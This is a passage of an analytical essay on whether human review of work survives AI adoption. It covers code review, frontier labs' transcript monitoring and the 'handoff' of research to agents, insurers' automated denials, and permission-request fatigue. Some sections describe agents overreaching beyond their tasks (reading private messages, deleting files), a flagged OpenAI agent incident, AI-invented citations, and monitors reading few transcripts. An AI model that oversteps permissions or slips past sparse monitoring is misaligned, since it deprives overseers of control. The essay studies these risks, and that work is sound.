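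Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much larger gap between AI-assisted and other work. In popular GitHub projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI got no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written without it. When the contributor had no earlier code in the project, the share was about 87% by the study's counts. But people reviewed or commented on about 98% of the merged pull requests that AI agents submitted from their own accounts.

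Gao and colleagues didn't analyze the reasons, although they suspect that many of the AI-assisted changes were simple. Formal decisions to skip review probably explain few of the cases, since the researchers found rules about AI agents in documents from only 19 of the 145 repositories they checked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-authored pull requests had no recorded review and that people visibly took part in only 16%.

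This may have been an early phase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to near the level for human work, about 14%, by early 2026. However, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that scrutiny fell, with the same reviewers approving agents' pull requests more often as they gained experience.

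Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it could count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests or people's appear to get more independent review. Gao and colleagues don't count the person who created the pull request, which makes review look rarer. Companies have to make the same choice in their rules. If a developer's approval of their own agent's work is enough, a person still approves every change, but nobody else needs to understand it.

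### What developers say about the load

Approval records don't show how much time reviewers had or what they were trying to do. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They asked a few hundred of the survey respondents how review had changed since their coworkers began coding with AI.

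| Change since AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Changes merged without a review the respondent wanted to give | 19% | 14% |

The last difference is too small to show that anything changed. Review at this company seems to have become shallower but not clearly less frequent, which fits overload better than a decision to remove it. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another complained that leaders expect AI to finish work in minutes and that their plans leave no time for review.

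The survey also bears on whether automated review is enough. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet respondents who had used AI found it slightly harder to keep up than those who had not. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, which would produce this pattern even if the tools help. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

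Reviewers may be checking details less closely partly by choice. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they now focus more on the design and purpose of a change. If software catches the small mistakes, a reviewer could write fewer comments and still prevent as much harm. Neither the survey nor the repository data measured how many serious faults reviewers caught.

Developers elsewhere also report heavier review loads, but they say they treat AI-authored work more strictly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Two thirds said they wait for automated tests to pass before reviewing an AI-authored change, and 65% said they were more likely to put off or skip one with a vague description.

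Rahman and colleagues also asked about refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. Once the tests had passed, 52% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's refactor without further explanation, but only 20% said so of an AI's. The AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which appears to use the same respondents, also reports lower initial trust in AI-authored changes. These answers fit the longer reviews that He and colleagues observed, but not the many unreviewed changes in Gao and colleagues' data. Respondents may have described the reviews they intend to do rather than the ones they do, or their stricter habits may be recent.

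Whether reviewers are overloaded also depends on what managers pay for. Newman and colleagues asked what respondents had done, or seen others do, about the problems with review. Of the respondents, 41% mentioned expecting authors to check their own work first, 31% assigning more people or hours to review, and 19% spending more on review tools or processes. After studying a company whose target covered only merged pull requests, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip a human reviewer.

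## What AI companies have done to the review of their own agents

The companies that build advanced AI are probably further along than any others in using AI agents for their own work. Most of the firms discussed so far bought AI and wanted a better return on it, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the AI and compete to improve it fastest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock offering ever. Investors would not support an offering that size from a company whose AI had disappointed. If these companies have cut human review too, weak returns can't be the only reason firms do it.

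### From doing the work to deciding what to do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies are delegating their research to agents. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They use "handoff" to mean a process that ends when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, performs, reviews or authorizes the work.

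Pistillo and colleagues divide the automation of AI research into three parts: execution, such as writing code and running experiments; review, which includes monitoring other agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their work; and decisions, such as which questions to study and whether to release a model. Based on public evidence, they judge that execution is almost fully automated, that review is quickly becoming so, and that decisions are the least automated.

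Their explanation applies the bottleneck argument to research, where a company that keeps slow human steps risks falling behind its rivals. They cite an Anthropic study from October 2026 in which sessions with Claude, the company's AI, spent around 80% of their time waiting for a person. But a session also waits while its user is asleep or busy with another agent, so much of that time may have nothing to do with review.

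Their main figures come from the companies' own reports, and each counts something different.

| Figure | Company report | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of merged code is Claude's | Anthropic's model announcement, November 2026 | Who wrote the code |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's report on measurements, September 2026 | Work in which Claude does most of a task and people supervise it |
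| AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 | Anthropic's report on measurements and its August 2026 risk report | Checks for misbehavior |
| 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions go to people for review | OpenAI's report on monitoring, March 2026 | Checks for misbehavior |

### What "written by AI" and "led by AI" mean

The first figure doesn't measure review, because a person can read every line that an AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains an earlier version of the figure, over 80% in May 2026. This was the share of lines of code merged into the company's main codebase that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.

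The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published as part of an effort to show outsiders how fast AI is taking over its research. The paper rates AI involvement on a six-level scale, from none to full autonomy. At "AI leads", the level just below full autonomy, an agent completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Anthropic reported no category of research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

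The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still matters for oversight, because someone who approves a finished result has seen fewer of the choices behind it than someone who directed each step. The same is true when a chain of AI steps has a single check at the end. In both cases, reviewers may catch less even if the number of approvals stays the same.

### Reading transcripts is not code review

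Anthropic's AI monitors read transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a session, and flag one or two in every thousand as possibly harmful. Other AI systems then filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the flag rate that the monitors read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

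A code reviewer checks whether a proposed change works and whether colleagues will be able to maintain it, normally before anyone merges it, while someone reading a transcript checks whether the agent did something it shouldn't have, usually after the session has ended. A company could have people review every code change but read only one transcript in a million, or the reverse.

The tiny share also isn't evidence of a decline, because there is no earlier, higher rate to compare it with. Software companies did not previously employ people to read a record of everything an engineer did in a day. The companies added transcript monitoring because they had begun using agents. The share will keep falling as agents do more, even if people read just as many transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues warn that, for much the same reason, ratios of human to AI activity will soon be of little use to policymakers.

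The companies have published less about code review itself. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. The company believes productivity rose less than eightfold, but reviewers still have to read all the code. Engineers who used to spend an hour a day reading one another's code would now need eight hours to read all of it at the same speed.

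Anthropic responded by having an automated reviewer read every proposed change before it merges. *When AI builds itself* describes engineers as still directing and reviewing Claude's code but doesn't give a figure for how many changes a person reads, so it's unclear whether the automated reviewer has replaced any human reviews or only added to them. Bodkin and colleagues studied the public code of organizations that develop AI and found that human review became less common only because a few accounts merged very large numbers of changes. Companies may review their private code differently.

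### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) seems to show the opposite. According to the news site Decrypt, it reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

Google DeepMind's 88% sounds far more cautious than Anthropic's 26%, but the two figures are compatible. A person who supervises an agent and corrects its course is steering it, so much of the work that Claude leads at Anthropic might count as steered under Google DeepMind's measure. The 88% also isn't a rate of human review, because someone can steer an agent toward a solution without reading its code, and can review a change that an agent made without any steering.

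Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. Engineers still had to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. So a company can have AI write most of its code and still require human approval, at least formally.

### Why the companies rely on automated review

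The most obvious reason is volume. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. At five minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 100,000 full-time readers. No company would hire that many, even if it had no competitors.

Reading only the flagged transcripts would be feasible. Reading 100,000 a week would take about 210 people at five minutes per transcript, or 1,250 at half an hour, which may be more realistic for a long session. A large AI company could afford the smaller team and perhaps the larger one. Anthropic has people read 50, so it has in effect judged that most flags aren't worth a person's time after the AI filtering. That may well be correct if most are false alarms, as flags from a cautious monitor tend to be.

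Speed is another reason. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, faster than any team of people could have searched all the agents' sessions. A person began to review the behavior three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

The companies also have evidence that AI review finds real faults. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the test shows that automated review adds to what people catch. The test left out the bugs that the engineers had caught, so it is not evidence that automated review could replace the engineers.

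Anthropic also reports that, over a year, its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on difficult tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Under the break-even rule, a lower error rate weakens the case for checking. However, staff would also make fewer corrections if they were looking less closely, and the company used Claude itself to judge whether a session had succeeded. A sample of finished work graded by people who had not taken part in it would be more convincing evidence.

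### Why Apollo is worried

Pistillo and colleagues accept that people can't read everything, but they worry that companies are handing over review before they know how to make agents reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree." An error in an ordinary firm's refund desk costs money, whereas an agent with the wrong goals that helps to train and test the next model might pass those goals on to successive, more capable models. Much of the harm could fall on the public, so the externality is unusually large.

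They also expect human review to become harder as agents take on more abstract work. It is easier to check whether a program runs than whether an agent chose the right research question. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

Pistillo and colleagues overstate the problem in one of their examples. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers reading a total of 50 transcripts a week would need about two years to clear them. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, and AI systems narrow them down before people see any. A backlog would form only if a much larger share of flags than usual needed human review, and the company could then assign more staff, as they concede.

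A better argument is that nobody outside the companies knows how well human review works. Anthropic has said that it did not test its human review extensively, and OpenAI lists standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known problems among agents' work and publishing the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested AI monitors for both companies, so it could gain work from such a rule. Still, the miss rate would be far more informative than the share of transcripts that people read.

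### The decisions that people still make

People still decide what the companies research and whether to take large or risky steps, such as releasing a model. Senior staff, including chief executives and safety committees, make these decisions.

Agents have begun to take over some of the smaller research decisions. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

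Another of Anthropic's tests suggests why people still make the larger decisions themselves. Researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked AI models what to do next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the colleague's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the colleague had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that always followed the model would gain at some points and lose at others, and it can't know beforehand which.

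Pistillo and colleagues, relying on industry forecasts, expect the companies to hand the remaining decisions to agents in 2027 or 2028. But companies need not let agents make every decision they are capable of making. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering requiring people to approve certain decisions, but did not say which ones.

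These are also the cheapest human checks to keep. If ten senior people spent a week on each of ten releases a year, that would take 100 working weeks, or about two full-time jobs, compared with at least 210 full-time jobs for reading the flagged transcripts. For a company racing its competitors, a week's delay may cost much more than the wages, but a bad release under its name could cost even more.

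### Whether a race is enough

AI companies have let software do most of the checking of their agents' conduct while demand for their AI was strong, so a firm can rely on few human checks even without weak returns. It is harder to say how much of this is due to competition, because a company with no rivals would also have too many transcripts for people to read and would also want faster research. These companies still face financial pressure. One that is about to sell shares to the public has forecasts to meet, much like the firms that had more injuries when they narrowly met analysts' expectations.

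Anthropic's own statements are the clearest sign that competition matters. The company expects that its figures on automation, oversight and computing would change if AI companies agreed to slow down together, according to its report on measurements. It also expects that it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such statements are easy to make, but they fit the prisoner's dilemma that can lead rival firms to drop review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Researchers at the nonprofit METR, who were examining the company at the time, estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year before and thought AI's own help was much of the reason, as Chan and Huamani report.

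Some AI companies may gain less than others from handing work to agents. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, and credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. If agents give a company only a small lead, its rivals have less reason to copy it.

Competition has more visibly affected outsiders' ability to check on AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other AI developers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that part was dropped midway. If companies could publish such details without helping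 rivals, they would have less reason to withhold them, and outsiders could then see how much human review remains.

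## What firms outside software have done

Few firms outside software keep public records of who checked what, so most of what outsiders know about human review in insurance, customer service or consulting comes from lawsuits, leaked documents and news reports. If 1,000 firms cut review and 20 of them fail in public, the press will write about those 20 whether the other 980 did well or badly. Such cases can't show how often firms cut review, but they show how it can happen in work where a mistake is harder to undo than a faulty line of code.

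### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the test or treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. Cigna pays automatically if they match, and one of its doctors has to sign off on the denial if they don't. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

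At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

PxDx is a simple matching rule, more than a decade old. Cigna (2023) said the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that it was an algorithm. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, but Cigna is right that PxDx isn't AI. The case still shows that a human approval can become a formality even when the software is very basic.

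The Cigna case also shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it before Cigna refused to pay, which former executives said cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying for cheap tests cost less than that, so Cigna paid for them without any review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so denying these claims made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost very little.

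So for these tests, Cigna began making a decision that had been too expensive to make with a careful check, rather than weakening a careful check it already had. Oversight would have appeared to increase if measured by the number of claims a doctor had signed.

In its defense, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to it. It says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and a doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that patients who used a doctor in its network should not receive a bill.

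In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It adds that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence. This argument is reasonable up to a point. If a policy settles the question, a doctor who reads the file has little to add, and a firm could remove that check.

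One of the refused claims shows where the argument fails. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have established. An independent reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test. A list of codes could not take account of the record, which a doctor could have considered in a few minutes.

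Cigna learns of few such mistakes. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to one of its documents. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described the economics as a matter of denying everything and seeing "which ones come back on appeal".

Courts have not yet decided whether the process was lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the benefits themselves, but let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna breached its duties as the manager of their health plans and broke California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to request permission to sue on behalf of everyone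 affected. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A second group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, is closer to what people now call AI, though it makes predictions rather than generating text. It compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving the hospital, for instance in a nursing facility. The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth later bought, began managing this care in July 2019 for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits.

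The two sides disagree about whether a person makes the decision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the patients' allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and that employees had to follow its output or risk losing their jobs. The patients also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because more than 90% of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed, as were more than 80% of the refusals to authorize care in advance. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected. If the goal applied to each patient, it left employees almost no room for their own judgment, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. A goal for the average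 stay would leave more.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one individually without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care.

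Even on this account, the software influences human review by helping to determine when it happens. Suppose nH Predict forecasts that a patient will leave on day 17 and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. Without the prediction, the review might have been on day 20. A doctor may then judge the case on its merits, but the tool has affected which patients come up for a possible denial and how early. This is a much weaker accusation than the patients make, and the effect could be harmless or even helpful if the predictions are good.

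A high reversal rate suggests that something is wrong with the first decision, but it doesn't give the error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. If the 900 who didn't appeal were all correctly denied, 9% of the denials were wrong. If their cases were as strong as the ones appealed, 90% were wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* explains that an appeal that goes further reaches an independent body, and that a loss there hurts the plan's rating.

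The closest thing to a before-and-after measure comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of refusing advance authorization rose each year as the insurer automated the process, according to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the same investigation as finding that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor and new software together, so the figures can't separate their effects. They also don't measure the time or care that went into each denial. Denials can rise because doctors look less closely, because the criteria become stricter, or because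 the insurer is catching stays that patients didn't need.

In 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims are based on the insurance contract, which states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

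In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients seek damages by arguing that they overpaid for their insurance, because they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get one. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and in August the two sides were still arguing over whether it had raised this defense too late. If the patients win, an insurer that drops a promised review could owe money to every customer, including those whose claims it handled correctly. Dropping the review would then cost far more than if the insurer had to compensate only the few who appeal.

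### Customer service and the return of staff

Customer service has produced the best-known reversals. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

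In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and dropped the cuts, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles.

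Klarna and the bank brought back or kept human workers, but those workers talk to customers themselves rather than oversee the AI by approving its answers before customers read them. Klarna also kept its AI assistant. Customer service usually had no such approval step before automation either, since phone agents answer without anyone's approval and a supervisor listens to a sample of calls later.

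Access to a human agent provides some oversight because customers can report a bad answer to someone who can correct it. The amount of oversight depends on whether customers recognize the mistake. Suppose a firm's AI assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a month, of which 400 concern payments that visibly fail to arrive and 600 confidently misstate customers' rights. Most customers with missing payments will ask for a person, but few of those misinformed about their rights will. Complaints will fall after the firm brings people back, and it may conclude that it has fixed the problem even though most of the wrong answers remain.

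The bank's main mistake was overestimating how much work the bot would save. It found out quickly because unanswered calls pile up, whereas errors that nobody checks for may go unnoticed.

### A consultant's report with invented sources

Professional firms sell work that clients often can't check, and they have traditionally had senior staff review what junior staff write. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the federal employment department a report on the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

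In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not confirm that AI had produced the errors, although language models are known to invent references.

Checking the references would have been cheap. At ten minutes each, 140 references would take about 23 hours to look up, which at A$200 an hour comes to about A$4,700, or about 1% of the fee. A partner who knew how likely invented sources were, and how they would damage the firm's reputation, would surely have paid for the check, so the break-even rule doesn't explain the lapse very well. More likely, the reviewers assumed that references in a finished draft were real, because human authors rarely invent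 them, and read for the argument instead. AI can introduce errors that an existing review wasn't designed to catch, so the review can become less effective even if the firm hasn't cut it back.

The correction, the disclosure and the refund dealt only with this report. Clients can learn little from them about who now checks the references in other reports. The person who found the errors worked for neither Deloitte nor the department, and could find them only because the report was public. Most consulting reports go to a single client and are not published.

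### What firms say they keep people for

MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies in industries including health care, insurance, manufacturing, and retail. The companies mostly used generative AI to speed up tedious bottlenecks, to help beginners learn faster, and to let one person take on a project that would once have needed a team of specialists.

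Having one person use AI to do work that a team once shared can remove checks that nobody had listed. When an engineer, a lawyer and an accountant work on a proposal together, each is likely to notice mistakes in their own field. If the engineer writes the whole proposal with AI, the firm saves the other two people's time but loses their informal review. The MIT researchers recommend preserving teamwork for other reasons, including mentoring and trust, but following their advice would also protect this kind of review.

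They also conclude that people must still supply context, interpret and improve the AI's results, and know the subject well enough to scrutinize them. This limits how much work a firm can give staff outside their expertise. An engineer, for example, can use AI to draft a contract clause but needs to know some contract law to judge it.

The researchers also see a moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because others will bear the consequences. A worker can hand in impressive AI-written work that hides errors or a lack of understanding. The researchers suggest making workers accountable for what they submit, planting random errors to test them, and rewarding those who stay vigilant. These are researchers' lessons from companies' early experiments, not measurements of how much checking the companies did before and after they adopted AI.

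Firms that have gone further with AI agents talk more about results. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), a Fortune article, draws on interviews with executives at Adobe, Salesforce, the technology services company Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents and then decided that the count was of little use. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Both changes should make oversight easier, since defining a good result is simpler for ten processes than for several hundred, but the executives describe them as ways to get a better return.

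Freeport-McMoRan's invoices contrast with insurance claims. The price of each load of material depends on its by-products, so the calculations are complicated. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and the company set specific measures of success for each process it gave to agents. If the agents undercharged by just 0.2% of that total, the company would lose $1 million, and its customers would have no reason to complain. The company therefore has a strong reason to measure accuracy even if no law or customer demands it.

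### How the settings compare

The settings differ in how soon an error comes to light, who bears it and whether anyone can undo it.

| Setting | When errors show | Who bears most of the loss | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a program | Often within days, but security holes can take years | The firm and its users | Usually, by reverting the change |
| Refusal to pay for a cheap test | When the bill arrives, if the patient suspects a mistake | The patient or doctor | Yes, but only after an appeal or a new claim |
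| Refusal of rehabilitation care | Within days or weeks, as the patient's condition worsens | The patient | Money can be repaid, but lost health often can't be restored |
| Customer service answer | From minutes to never, depending on the question | The customer, then the firm if the customer leaves | Usually |
| Consultant's report | Months later or never | The client and people affected by its decisions | The text, but perhaps not the decisions |
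| Invoice | At payment if too high, perhaps never if too low | The customer or the firm | Usually |

If firms matched review to the harm errors cause, they would check most carefully where errors are hardest to reverse. Software companies do something like this when they let low-risk changes through without human review and have people check the rest. Insurance is the worrying exception. The judge in the UnitedHealth case accepted, for the purpose of letting the suit proceed, that patients who went without care had suffered harm that later payment could not repair. But an insurer has a financial reason to check more carefully only if it has to pay for that harm.

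Firms corrected themselves fastest where the loss quickly reached someone who could hurt the firm. Commonwealth Bank took about a month, Deloitte's client had a corrected report within about three months, and Klarna changed course after fifteen months. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before journalists described it. Five or six cases can't establish a rule, and the insurers deny that they had anything to correct. But the order is what one would expect if firms respond to losses that they can see and that fall on them, and it gives little reason to expect them to restore a check just because its absence does serious harm.

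Better evidence may come from the courts. The magistrate judge has ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies and training materials on nursing-facility claims from January 2017 onward, two and a half years before it began using nH Predict. She also ordered it to produce records from November 2017 onward of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. If those documents become public, they could show what the company asked of its reviewers before and after it adopted the software.

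## Whether the people who remain still check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", an article about people who supervise automatic systems. Automation takes over the routine tasks and leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they lose practice at the work they may suddenly have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

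If they are right, a firm can keep all its checkpoints and still lose much of their protection. Suppose the clerk at the refund desk approves or rejects 1,000 drafts a week, and 50 are wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 wrong refunds through. If the catch rate falls to 30%, 35 get through, even though a person still reviews every draft.

### Too many approvals

Many AI agents ask permission before they change a file, send a message or spend money. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners who use such agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person interviewed for the study said, "There's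 no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

Researchers call this approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A better test is to have an agent request approval for actions it shouldn't take.

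In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how 113 people with no professional software background supervised an AI agent. Each person oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

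| | Approve every action | AI model filters requests | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in the end | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who set rules put off the decision 81% of the time by choosing "ask", and then usually said yes. Their 67% rate isn't fully comparable with the other rates because people who chose "never" for private data, for example, didn't see those requests again. But this group also blocked the fewest overreaching actions overall. All three groups felt about equally in control.

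The people with the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreaching ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on fatigue. But the exercise took about eleven minutes, and fatigue may need weeks to develop. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind, and the exercise put no real money or data at risk. Still, asking a person first was a weak barrier even when the person wasn't tired. About a third of those who had to approve every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

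### Mistakes that look reasonable

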